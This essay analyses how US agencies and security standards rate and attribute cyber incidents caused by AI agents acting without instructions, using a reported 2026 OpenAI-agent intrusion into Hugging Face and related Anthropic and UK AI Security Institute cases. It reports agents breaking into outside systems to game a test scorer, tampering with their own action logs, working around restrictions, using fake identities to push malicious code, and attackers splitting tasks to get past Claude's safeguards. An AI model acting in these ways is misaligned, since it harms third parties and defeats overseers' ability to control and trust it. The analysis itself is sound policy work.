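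METR and Redwood also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had not properly earned. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the answers to the test, but the agents already had a way of producing answers. Establishing the motive took five weeks and access to the agents' written reasoning. A victim looking at the stolen files could not have told the two motives apart, and would more likely have suspected industrial espionage.

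Critics dispute how far the outside review confirms OpenAI's account. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and done. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they had a few days at OpenAI's offices. The review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the laboratories' goodwill for future access.

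These criticisms are fair, but they concern what the review may have missed more than what it found. Investigators who wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to raise the number of attackers from a couple to 700. The transcripts are also good evidence that nobody directed the break-in, since they show agents joining over several days and giving reasons related to the test. A hidden instruction from an outsider would not easily explain that.

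More troublingly, the agents ran what the investigators described to Forlini as a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions in order to get past the scorer. The investigators noticed, but a claim that an agent acted without instructions depends heavily on the operator's logs, and the agents had access to some of them. Logs that a suspect could edit would not normally be accepted as evidence without a copy from somewhere else.

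### What the federal government said

The FBI has said nothing publicly about the source of the intrusion. It declined to comment to Reuters and Fox Business, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that, at the end of July, it was still unclear when Hugging Face had gone to the FBI and what had happened inside the government afterwards.

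CISA, the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director did not immediately answer Reuters' questions for *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026). This tells us little, since agencies often miss reporters' deadlines. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The following week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*.

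Two senior officials spoke on 4 August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, but CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports no finding from either about Hugging Face. Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, said that the government wanted a network of connections with industry that could adapt when a breach happened, and that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, praised a new clearing house for reporting software flaws.

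The silence could have innocent explanations. The FBI routinely declines to discuss investigations, whether or not one exists. PPD-41 leaves public statements mainly to victims, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI had published long accounts. Officials may have seen no need to announce what the operator had already admitted. But the government does not seem to have said whether it checked the admission, or whether it considered the incident significant, which would have given the FBI and CISA their formal lead roles.

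Legislators and state officials were more active, and they directed their questions to OpenAI. In a letter on 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked the company for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Days later, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Two members of the House proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act".

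In September Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation and demanded OpenAI's internal communications by 1 October. He accused the company of withholding important details from its August report (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

### Anthropic's disclosures and a British case

On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year. Nobody had detected the intrusions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026). The announcement came just over a week after OpenAI's.

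Anthropic then searched its records and reported the results in September, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Four of its models had reached the open internet during tests that an outside partner had built. One of them attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

The cause was different from the one in OpenAI's case. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If the test called for attacking a simulated company, Claude may have been doing roughly what it was told, but to a real target. The action was uninstructed in the sense that nobody directed an attack on that company. But it also resulted from a configuration error, and an investigator who recorded only that the action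 was uninstructed would miss the mistake that most needed fixing.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and everyday use inside the company. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

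In the best-known example, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips from the public about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police learned its source only after Anthropic found it in its own records. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

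The tip did little harm, but the case shows how easily such an event can leave no trace of its cause. Tip websites are built for people, and nothing on the form would have suggested that this tip came from an AI company's test. A detective who took it seriously and then found it to be false would have looked for a hoaxer or someone trying to mislead the investigation.

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, then used invented online identities to pressure the volunteer who maintains the project to approve it. The volunteer refused, and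 the institute found no resulting harm.

If the volunteer had complained to the police, the suspects would have been people who did not exist. The case also shows that AI companies are not the only operators of AI systems. A government institute was testing models supplied by two companies, so establishing whose AI was responsible would not have identified who was running it.

### Attacks that people ran with AI

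In September 2025 Anthropic found that somebody was using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. In November Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

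The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

To a victim, the 2025 attack that Anthropic investigated might have looked much like the Hugging Face intrusion. In both, software tried huge numbers of commands faster than any human team could. Anthropic named a state-sponsored group and OpenAI named its own models, and both were probably right, because the incidents differed in who had chosen the targets and why. The companies could see this difference because they held the records of what people had asked the models to do. In the 2025 attack, the attackers ran the agents, but Anthropic could still see their instructions because it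 supplied the model.

Anthropic published little of the evidence that pointed to China, so outsiders could not check that part of its conclusion. Still, it named the kind of culprit federal agencies expect.

The federal warnings of late 2026 also concerned attacks run by people. On 30 November, CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, which are software kits for running AI agents in attacks. The term describes a tool, which implies that someone is using it. Five days later, the FBI issued a notice about "malicious cyber actors".

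| Who described the incident | Words for the source | Whether a person directed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | "Autonomous AI agent system", and also "the attacker" | Assumed so |
| OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | "A combination of OpenAI models" | No |
| FBI, 5 December 2026 | "Malicious cyber actors" | Yes, but it named nobody |

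The FBI's phrase is standard and commits the bureau to very little beyond a claim of malice. If the FBI had used the same words in a warning about Hugging Face on 16 July, almost everyone would have accepted the warning, and only the discovery on 20 July would have shown that it was wrong.

The December notice may still be correct. A two-month campaign against government bodies is much more likely to have people behind it than a break-in that ends after a weekend, and the FBI may have evidence it has not published. It would still be useful to know whether the bureau considered the alternative. A phrase such as "unidentified source using AI agents" would cover both possibilities until investigators ruled one out.

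OpenAI was more careful in its August report. It used "threat actors" for people who might copy the technique, and called its own agents "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The second phrase is clumsy, but it describes what happened without implying that a criminal was involved.

### The outages of November 2026

Officials mostly put the federal outages of November 2026 down to technical faults, which is also a form of attribution. PPD-41 gives no agency the job of ruling out an attacker when a system fails. The staff who run the system usually make that judgement first, because they have its logs and need to get it working again. Outside investigators tend to arrive only if something looks deliberate.

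In most cases the staff are right, since computers often fail for ordinary reasons. But an AI agent can cause a failure that looks just as ordinary. The internal service at OpenAI stopped working late on 4 July because of a flood of activity from the company's agents. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. If they had only restarted the service, the incident would have been recorded as an overloaded server. There is no public evidence that agents caused the federal outages.

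### What the cases can show

The clearest cases of AI systems acting without instructions are clear because their operators disclosed them. OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic and the British institute published what they had found in their own tests. Criminals and foreign intelligence services rarely admit to attacks, so investigators have long experience of proving a case against someone who denies it, but they have not publicly done this with an AI agent.

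One episode shows that outsiders can sometimes attribute activity without the operator's help. For about two months in 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming website, as a message board for tips on cheating in tests. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site.

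According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and no US law required it to report this one. The European Commission said it had received a report from the company but would not say when. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to answer.

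The researchers' attribution was correct, but they were lucky in their evidence. A human prankster could have chosen the same account names, and agents that tried harder to hide would have used others. It was reasonable to doubt the attribution until OpenAI confirmed it. Even a careful investigation of the website could show only whose agents they were, not what they had been instructed to do.

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often agents do such things. Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police had filed their tip as spam. Nearly all the known incidents come from organisations that professionally test AI models and keep full transcripts. The software firm whose payroll agent logged in to a supplier's server might keep a few weeks of logs, and would have little reason to read them unless the supplier complained.

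If OpenAI had said nothing about Hugging Face, the server's name would probably have led the FBI to the company before long, and a court could have ordered it to hand over its transcripts. Investigators would then have had to decide whether an employee had sent the agents, an outsider had taken over OpenAI's systems, or the agents had acted without instructions. They would have relied on the suspect company's own records, some of which the agents had tried to alter. No federal agency is publicly known to have made that judgement about an AI system against the wishes of the company that ran it.

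## Scales that rank how severe an incident is

Federal officials usually have to rate an incident's severity before they know who or what caused it. The rating matters because the FBI and CISA take up their formal lead roles only when an incident is significant. Officials have two scales. Agencies use the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, a chart with six levels, to agree on how serious an incident is for the country. CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System converts eight entries about an incident into a score from 0 to 100. Officials can use both scales without naming a culprit, but the culprit can still affect the result.

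### The six levels of the schema

The government adopted the schema in 2016 under PPD-41, the directive that assigns lead agencies. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* of the same year defines the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, national government security or the lives of US citizens |
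| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect any of these |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect any of these |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

An incident counts as significant at level 3 or above. Under CISA's 2024 draft of a new plan, some coordination between agencies could begin at level 2.

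The words "unlikely", "may" and "likely" separate levels 1, 2 and 3, and the main difference between levels 3 and 4 is that "demonstrable" becomes "significant". The schema has no figures, unlike the AI bills that set loss thresholds, so two careful officials could put the same incident on different levels. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, criticised PPD-41 for providing no standard method of ranking incidents on the scale. CISA more or less accepts this in its draft, which describes the schema as a qualitative baseline for discussion.

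None of the definitions mentions an attacker. The 2016 plan sets the levels beside the government's scale for physical disasters such as floods, which have no intent behind them. But harm to foreign relations often depends on who caused it. The theft of a defence supplier's files could start a diplomatic crisis if a foreign ministry was responsible, but not if a teenager was. CISA's draft also lists threat intelligence and "geopolitical context" among the information that officials use to set the level. The level can therefore change with the culprit even if the damage to the victim's network is identical.

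### What to write under "intended consequence"

The schema has two more columns, for observed actions and for intended consequence. The observed actions are preparation, engagement, presence and effect. The payroll agent's attempt to log in to the supplier's server with the password it had found was engagement. Once it had logged in, it had a presence there, and copying the staff records was an effect. An official can fill in the observed actions column from the server's logs without knowing whether a person or a program entered the commands.

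The entries in the intended consequence column range from nuisances, such as defacing a website, through stealing sensitive information and committing financial crime, to destroying data, damaging equipment and causing physical harm. *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the column as an assessment of the attacker's intent and the potential damage, which assumes that the attacker wanted something.

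An official filling it in for the intrusion at Hugging Face, knowing that OpenAI's agents had acted without instructions, would have three options. She could leave it blank, which would be honest but would omit something investigators learned. She could enter what OpenAI intended, which was to measure how well its models could hack, but that wouldn't be useful to the victim. Or she could enter "Steal sensitive information", which is close enough to what the agents were trying to do, which was to take information that would help them get past an automatic scorer.

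The agents' own goal is the best of these answers, because the column is mainly useful for predicting what an intruder will do next. For example, an intruder who wants to copy files quietly has a reason to keep the servers running, but one who wants to embarrass the company may not. An agent's goal, if known, can support the same kind of prediction.

The goal is a weaker guide for an AI agent, though. Cheating on a test sounds like a trivial goal, and few officials would have inferred from it that hundreds of agents were about to break into another company. A human criminal usually has some sense of which methods are out of proportion to the gain, or at least of the likely prison sentence, but an agent may not. Officials should therefore give the harm and the observed actions more weight than the goal.

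Under CISA's draft, officials can rate an incident even if an entry is blank. They characterise the observed activity, consider the incident's scope and scale, and then apply the general definitions. The intended consequence informs the level they choose but doesn't determine it by itself.

### How the scoring system reaches a number

CISA uses the scoring system to decide which incidents need attention first. Its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since April 2017, require civilian federal agencies to report an incident within an hour of their security team identifying it. CISA then has an hour to return a tracking number and a risk rating. Companies can report voluntarily, and CISA can score their incidents too. To speed up the first report, CISA moved the analysis of the cause to the closing phase, so the initial rating will often come before anyone has seriously investigated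 the source.

The rating uses eight categories.

| Category | What CISA assesses |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | Harm to services, in eight steps from none to the denial of a critical service |
| Observed activity | What the intruder did, using stages that match an intelligence framework |
| Location of observed activity | Seven levels, from the outer edge of a business network to safety systems such as fire suppression, plus "unknown" |
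| Actor characterization | The type of actor, if known |
| Information impact | The data lost or damaged, in eight steps from none to the destruction of a critical system |
| Recoverability | Four steps, from a predictable recovery with existing resources to no recovery at all |
| Cross-sector dependency | How far other industries depend on the victim |
| Potential impact | The national effect if the victim's service failed completely |

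The highest level of functional impact includes the phrase "loss of control", which here means a victim losing control of a critical system, not an AI system escaping human control.

Each possible entry is worth a number of points, and each category has a weight. As the OSCE, a European security organisation, explains in a report on how countries classify incidents, CISA multiplies the points by the weight in each category and adds up the results. CISA then rescales the total so that the lowest possible combination of entries scores 0 and the highest scores 100:

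Score = 100 × (total − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

The score places the incident in one of seven priority bands. The bands use the schema's names, except that CISA divides Baseline into Minor and Negligible. The band affects how urgently CISA responds, what help it offers and whether it alerts senior officials. The guidelines define the bands in words but do not give the score range for each.

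CISA does not appear to have published the weights it uses, so outsiders can't check how much any category, including the one about the actor, contributes to its score. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an online calculator from a team that is now part of CISA, follows the real method but has "notional" settings that differ from the agency's own. Letting organisations choose their own weights is reasonable, since a hospital and a bank have different priorities.

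### The entry for the actor

CISA's guidelines define actor characterization as the type of actor or actors involved, "if known". They list the permitted values for functional impact, information impact, recoverability and location, but not for the actor, and CISA does not seem to have published those values elsewhere. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the permitted actor types include an AI system, or even an accident.

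The short definition still assumes that the source of an incident is an actor that belongs to a type, which suits states, criminals and insiders. According to CSIS, the category covers the actor's capabilities and intentions. In most human attackers, capability and hostile intent tend to go together. A foreign intelligence service usually has both, and a curious student usually has neither. The Hugging Face agents were skilled enough for outside experts to suspect a foreign government, yet had no hostility towards the company. An analyst would put them near the top of the list if scoring capability, but near the bottom if scoring hostile intent.

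The scale that CSIS proposes for South Korea could underrate an attack by an uninstructed AI agent. It rates an attacker's intent as high for state-sponsored and international hacking groups, medium for criminals after money, and low for "opportunistic or unintentional actors with no clear objectives". An uninstructed agent would probably be rated low because nobody intended the attack, even though the agent may have a very clear objective and pursue it for days. If that rating reduced the overall severity, officials might respond more slowly to an agent that was still inside a network.

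Under the guidelines, CISA's incident handlers and analysts characterise the actor independently, so agencies that report an incident do not have to. Federal rules rarely assign particular officials to decide what kind of actor was involved. This arrangement keeps the decision away from the operator, who might prefer a milder description. However, CISA uses the entry to set its own priorities, and it doesn't bind the FBI or amount to a public attribution.

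The 2016 plan tells investigators to attach confidence levels to their attributions, but CISA's guidelines don't mention any way to record that confidence in the actor entry. An analyst who thinks a state is probably responsible may have to choose between entering a state as if that were certain and entering nothing.

### Major incidents that agencies must report to Congress

Another test applies when the victim is a federal agency. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires agencies to report a "major incident" to Congress within seven days of identifying it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, defines that term.

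In recent years, OMB's definition has covered any incident or breach of personal information that is likely to do demonstrable harm to the interests PPD-41 lists, such as national security and public confidence. A breach counts automatically if someone gains unauthorised access to, steals, alters or deletes the personal information of 100,000 or more people. OMB normally reissues its guidance every year, so agencies have to check the latest memorandum for changes.

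The affected agency decides whether its incident is major. CISA suggests that label for any incident it rates High or above, but cannot impose it. Under the White House annex to PPD-41, every major incident is also a significant incident, so declaring one brings in the FBI and CISA as formal leads.

The 100,000-person rule applies regardless of who or what caused the incident. If an AI agent acting without instructions copied the tax records of 200,000 people, the tax authority would have to tell Congress within a week, even if it did not know what had copied them. FISMA's definition of an incident also includes violations of an agency's own security policies, so it could cover violations by an AI agent that the agency itself was running.

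Describing how such an incident happened would be more awkward. Agencies report the "attack vector", or route of attack, if they know it, and CISA's list of nine includes phishing emails, websites and stolen equipment. For an agency's own AI agent, the nearest match is "improper usage", which means that an authorised user broke the rules, but that suggests an employee installing forbidden software. "Other" would be more accurate but would give CISA almost no information, and "unknown" is meant for a first report.

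### Scoring the Hugging Face intrusion

No federal agency has published a rating of the Hugging Face intrusion. The rating below is based on the companies' public accounts, with assumptions where those accounts or CISA's rules leave gaps.

Level 2 of the severity schema fits this incident best. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had taken control of machines in its live systems, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked computers). But it found no tampering with its public models, and its published software was clean. In mid-July it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The incident might therefore have affected the economy or public confidence, but there was little evidence that it was likely to. This rating assumes that a threat to Hugging Face's users matters to the wider economy, which is plausible because many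 developers download models from the site.

If the culprit were a foreign state, an official could reasonably raise the incident to level 3, because a state's theft from an American AI company would probably harm foreign relations and might harm national security. Those concerns mostly disappear if an AI agent acted without instructions, but public confidence becomes a bigger concern. Fifteen state attorneys general and several members of Congress took up the case largely because AI agents had acted by themselves. Level 2 still seems right, since political attention is not the same as lost public confidence, but there is a fair argument for level 3.

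The example's scoring system needs more assumptions, all of them illustrative and not CISA's. It gives all eight categories equal weight. Where CISA has published an ordered list of entries, the points rise in even steps from 0 to 100. They rise the same way across the demo's four stages of observed activity, which match the schema's.

| Category | Entry | Basis | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Significant impact to critical services | The intruder controlled whole machines. Assumes that they were critical. | 86 |
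| Observed activity | Effect | The agents took data. Assumes that theft counts as an effect. | 100 |
| Location | Level 3, network management | The agents reached cluster credentials. Assumes that these belong at this level. | 33 |
| Information impact | Core credential compromise | The agents took cloud and cluster credentials. Assumes that these were core ones. | 86 |
| Recoverability | Supplemented | Outside specialists helped. Assumes a predictable recovery time. | 33 |
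| Cross-sector dependency | Low | Assumption only | 25 |
| Potential impact | Low | Assumption only | 25 |
| Actor | Unknown | Hugging Face did not know the source on 16 July. Assumes that unknown earns no points. | 0 |

The points add up to 388, and dividing by eight gives a score of about 49. If the actor were a foreign state, worth the full 100 points, and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 61.

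No published entry covers an uninstructed agent. If CISA's analysts had to leave the actor as unknown, the score would stay at 49. If they gave the agent 50 points because it was highly capable but not hostile, the score would be 55. If they considered only its capability, the score could be 61, the same as for the state.

The cut-offs determine whether these differences change the priority band. If the seven bands were equally wide, each would cover about 14 points. Scores of 49 and 55 would then be Medium, and 61 would be High, the level at which an incident counts as significant. With other cut-offs, all three scores might fall in the same band.

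How much the actor can change the score depends on the actor category's share of the total weight. If all eight categories had equal weight, changing the actor could move the score by at most 12.5 points. If the actor category had twice the weight of each of the others, the maximum would be 22 points, and if CISA gave it no weight, the actor would not affect the score. People outside CISA can tell that the method allows the actor to affect the score, but not how much it does in practice.

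### When nobody knows the source

Severity depends mostly on the harm, but the culprit can decide the level of an incident that is close to a boundary. A good reason to allow this is that a skilled and hostile intruder who has done little damage so far may be preparing to do a lot, and a scale based only on past harm would miss that danger. Other countries, however, use scales with no entry for the culprit. Canada's Injury Test, as CSIS describes it, sorts incidents into four levels by the harm they do and the number of people and organisations they affect.

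An incident with an unknown source can therefore get too low a rating. US-CERT's demo counts an unselected entry as 0 and shows a notice that the score is inaccurate until every entry is complete. CISA's internal version may treat an unknown actor differently. If it doesn't, a case that investigators understand poorly would get less attention than one they have already solved, and so become harder to solve.

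As a simple precaution, officials could score each unattributed incident twice, once with the lowest actor entry and once with the highest. If both scores fall in the same band, they can set the priority without waiting for an attribution. Otherwise, they should use the higher band until they know more. On the assumptions above, the Hugging Face incident would have scored between 49 and 61 on 16 July, which might have justified treating it as significant for the four days before OpenAI identified its agents.

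This would not help with many small incidents that share a cause, as in the example of two hundred firms whose agents each copied a few files. According to CSIS, the scoring system handles simultaneous, related incidents poorly and relies on experts' judgement instead of set criteria. If CISA's analysts had marked each of the two hundred reports as low priority, they would have little reason to look for a common source.

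## Lists of possible culprits in security standards and criminal law

Analysts usually record the source of an incident by choosing from a standard list, and most lists include some mix of people, organisations, faulty equipment and natural disasters. An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems without instructions fits these categories poorly, because it acts like a human intruder but nobody directed it. Such an incident is easier to classify by what happened to the victim than by who did it. Criminal law and sanctions apply only to people and organisations, so there may be nobody to punish for a break-in that no one ordered.

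CISA has not published the list of actor types in its scoring system, but several other lists of possible culprits are public. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which about 700 OpenAI agents acted without instructions, is a good test of those public lists.

### Adversary, accident or broken software

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) sorts "threat sources" into four types. NIST wrote the guide for organisations planning their defences, not for investigators, and offers the list as an example to adapt.

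| Type | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | "Individuals, groups, organizations, or states that seek to exploit" an organisation's dependence on computers | Insider, competitor, nation-state |
| Accidental | "Erroneous actions taken by individuals" in their everyday work | User, administrator |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, due to ageing or conditions beyond what their designers expected | Storage, power supply, operating system |
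| Environmental | Disasters, and failures of outside infrastructure that the organisation relies on | Fire, hurricane, telecommunications outage |

The agents behaved like an adversary, but they were not individuals or states. Although 700 cooperating agents are a group in some sense, NIST clearly meant groups of people. OpenAI is an organisation, but it did not seek to exploit Hugging Face. "Accidental" would suit a mistake by OpenAI's staff, such as letting the tests continue, but would not cover the attack itself. "Structural", which also covers worn-out disks, is the only type that mentions software, so an analyst who read the definitions literally would probably put the agents there.

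That choice matters because NIST has analysts assess capability, intent and targeting for adversaries, but only the range of effects for the other three types. An analyst who chose "structural" would have no reason to ask how capable the agents were, what they were trying to do or which company they might target next. Yet an agent, unlike faulty software, may well look for another way in when somebody changes a password.

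NIST's scales for adversaries fit the agents surprisingly well. The top level of capability describes a highly expert, well-resourced adversary that can support "multiple successful, continuous, and coordinated attacks". Hundreds of agents that shared tips and joined the attack over several days come close to that description. The intent scale mostly ranks adversaries by what they want and how much they worry about detection. An adversary rates as moderate if it wants specific sensitive information, establishes a foothold to get it and tries to stay hidden. The agents did the first two. They also tampered with logs of their own actions, but they did so to get past the test's automatic scorer, so it's debatable whether this counts as hiding from the victim.

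An organisation could therefore add AI agents to the adversarial type and use the existing scales, without deciding whether software can be malicious. This would be a small change, and NIST invites organisations to tailor the list.

### Whether software can be an actor

Security teams often exchange information about attacks in a format called STIX, so that one company's software can read another's warnings. *STIX v2.1* (2025), a draft correction to the standard from OASIS, which maintains it, defines a record as a set of objects and the links between them. For example, a "threat actor" object can have a "uses" link to a "tool" and an "attributed-to" link to an "identity", the real person or organisation behind an alias.

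The standard describes threat actors as individuals, groups or organisations that analysts believe have malicious intent. It suggests twelve types: activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker, accidental insider, disgruntled insider, nation-state, sensationalist, spy, terrorist and unknown. On 16 July, when Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, "unknown" would have been accurate. A week later OpenAI had identified the source, but "unknown" would still have been the least misleading of the twelve.

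An analyst could try to work around this with the identity object, which has a class called "system" for computer systems. She could create an identity called "OpenAI research agents" in that class and attribute the attack to it. The format would allow this, but the class seems intended for things like monitoring software that generates reports, and the record would still contain a threat actor, which implies malice.

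Calling the agents a tool is no better. OASIS defines tools as "legitimate software that can be used by threat actors to perform attacks", which describes an AI model fairly well. STIX allows a direct link from a tool to its target, with no threat actor in the record. But the link means that somebody is using the tool against the target, so a reader would assume the analyst had not yet found the user.

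Two features of STIX would help an analyst record an AI agent as an actor. The list of actor types is open, so she can enter "ai-agent", although other teams' software may not recognise it. STIX also has separate fields for an actor's goals and its motivation. She could enter "learn how the scorer works" as a goal and leave the motivation blank, which avoids the question of whether an agent has one.

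VERIS, a vocabulary that the telecoms company Verizon uses for its annual report on data breaches, defines actors much more loosely. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) defines them as "entities that cause or contribute to an incident" and allows their actions to be unintentional. Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, from the 2024 report, counts God, "Mother Nature" and random chance as external actors. In an earlier edition, Verizon recorded a fire, a hurricane and a tornado that had scattered paper records as external actors of the type "Force majeure". Under a definition this broad, an AI agent could probably count as an actor too.

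In 2024 Verizon jokingly wrote that it would not be adding "Evil AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to its list of possible culprits, despite pressure from "a vocal minority of the cybersecurity community". This was reasonable at the time, because its incident data contained no sign of attackers using generative AI. But an AI system doesn't have to be evil or generally intelligent to cause a breach, and Verizon already counts a tornado as a possible culprit without requiring malice. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) still treated AI as a tool, describing it as something that speeds up attacks.

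VERIS would probably classify the intrusion as "hacking", one of Verizon's seven categories of action, by an external actor of the type "other". The motive is less obvious. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) includes "Not Applicable (unintentional action)", which is right for OpenAI but fits poorly with "hacking", since hacking is usually deliberate. Verizon also uses the motive "convenience", typically for employees who cut corners, as the agents arguably did.

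More importantly, OpenAI might not appear in the record at all. VERIS leaves out anyone whose only role was a contributory error. If an employee misconfigures a program and a criminal then breaks in through it, only the criminal is an actor. By the same rule, if the agents counted as the actor, OpenAI might be left out because it had only failed to contain them. If software could not be an actor, OpenAI would be the only candidate. Adding an entry for AI agents to VERIS, and requiring analysts to name the operator whenever they use it, would avoid this problem. Adding the entry would be technically easy because the permitted values are kept in a separate file from the main structure and updated more often.

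### Recording what happened instead of who did it

The Defense Department's incident categories are easier to apply because they mostly describe the effect on a computer system. The categories, numbered 0 to 9, come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 6510.01B* (2012), a manual for handling incidents on military networks. If the agents had broken into a military network the way they broke into Hugging Face, five of the categories might have seemed relevant.

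| Category | What it covers | Whether it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Root level intrusion | Unauthorised access with an administrator's powers | Yes, if the agents had full control of machines |
| 2. User level intrusion | Unauthorised access with an ordinary user's powers | Yes, but category 1 takes precedence |
| 5. Non-compliance activity | Authorised users who put systems at risk, for example by breaking policy | No, because the agents had no authorisation |
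| 7. Malicious logic | Software "designed and/or deployed by adversaries with malicious intentions" | No, because nobody had malicious intentions |
| 9. Explained anomaly | Suspicious events that prove non-malicious and fit no other category | No, because category 1 fits |

Category 1 applies regardless of who gained access or why. Under the manual, interactive access can include automated tools that open a channel to or from a system.

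An investigator who learned that nobody had meant any harm might later reclassify the incident as an "explained anomaly" (category 9), especially as the manual's examples include malfunctions and false alarms. The rules don't allow this when another category fits, and anyone who uses category 9 must explain why no other category does. Staff must rebuild a system from trusted copies after an incident in category 1, 2 or 7, but the manual doesn't require this for category 9, so a wrong label could leave an agent's hidden accounts in place.

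In their manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also tell responders to find an incident's root cause, normally before restoring the system. Root cause here means the conditions that let the intruder in, such as a missing software patch. If an AI agent broke in without being told to, someone would also need to find out why it tried, and the manual has no step for that.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8530.03* (2023) requires responders to determine "an incident's origin and the responsible party", including the most probable actors or groups and how far a state was responsible. It ranks state responsibility on a ten-step scale, from a government that tries to stop attacks by others to one that attacks using both its own forces and hired ones.

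One step, "state-rogue-conducted", covers attacks by "out-of-control elements of the cyber forces of the national government". The department presumably had disobedient officers in mind, but the words would also fit a foreign military's AI agent that attacked without orders. No step would fit a private company's agent, because the scale covers only states. Still, officials can use this step to hold a government partly responsible for an attack while recording that the government did not order it, and they could make the same distinction for a company.

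### Lists with an entry for AI

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers compiled from published lists of AI risks, does include AI systems as a possible cause. It labels each risk by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other), by whether the outcome is intentional, and by whether the risk arises before or after a system's release. The researchers designed these labels for risks in general, but the labels can also describe incidents.

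In the Hugging Face incident, the entity is clearly "AI", but intent is harder to label. The repository defines an outcome as intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal. The agents were trying to get into Hugging Face, so their success was expected from their point of view but not from OpenAI's. "Intentional" is the better label because the intent label should describe the same party as the entity label, which is the AI. But a reader who sees only "AI, intentional" may imagine a system that wanted to hurt someone. The timing is also ambiguous, since both a released model and an unreleased one took part.

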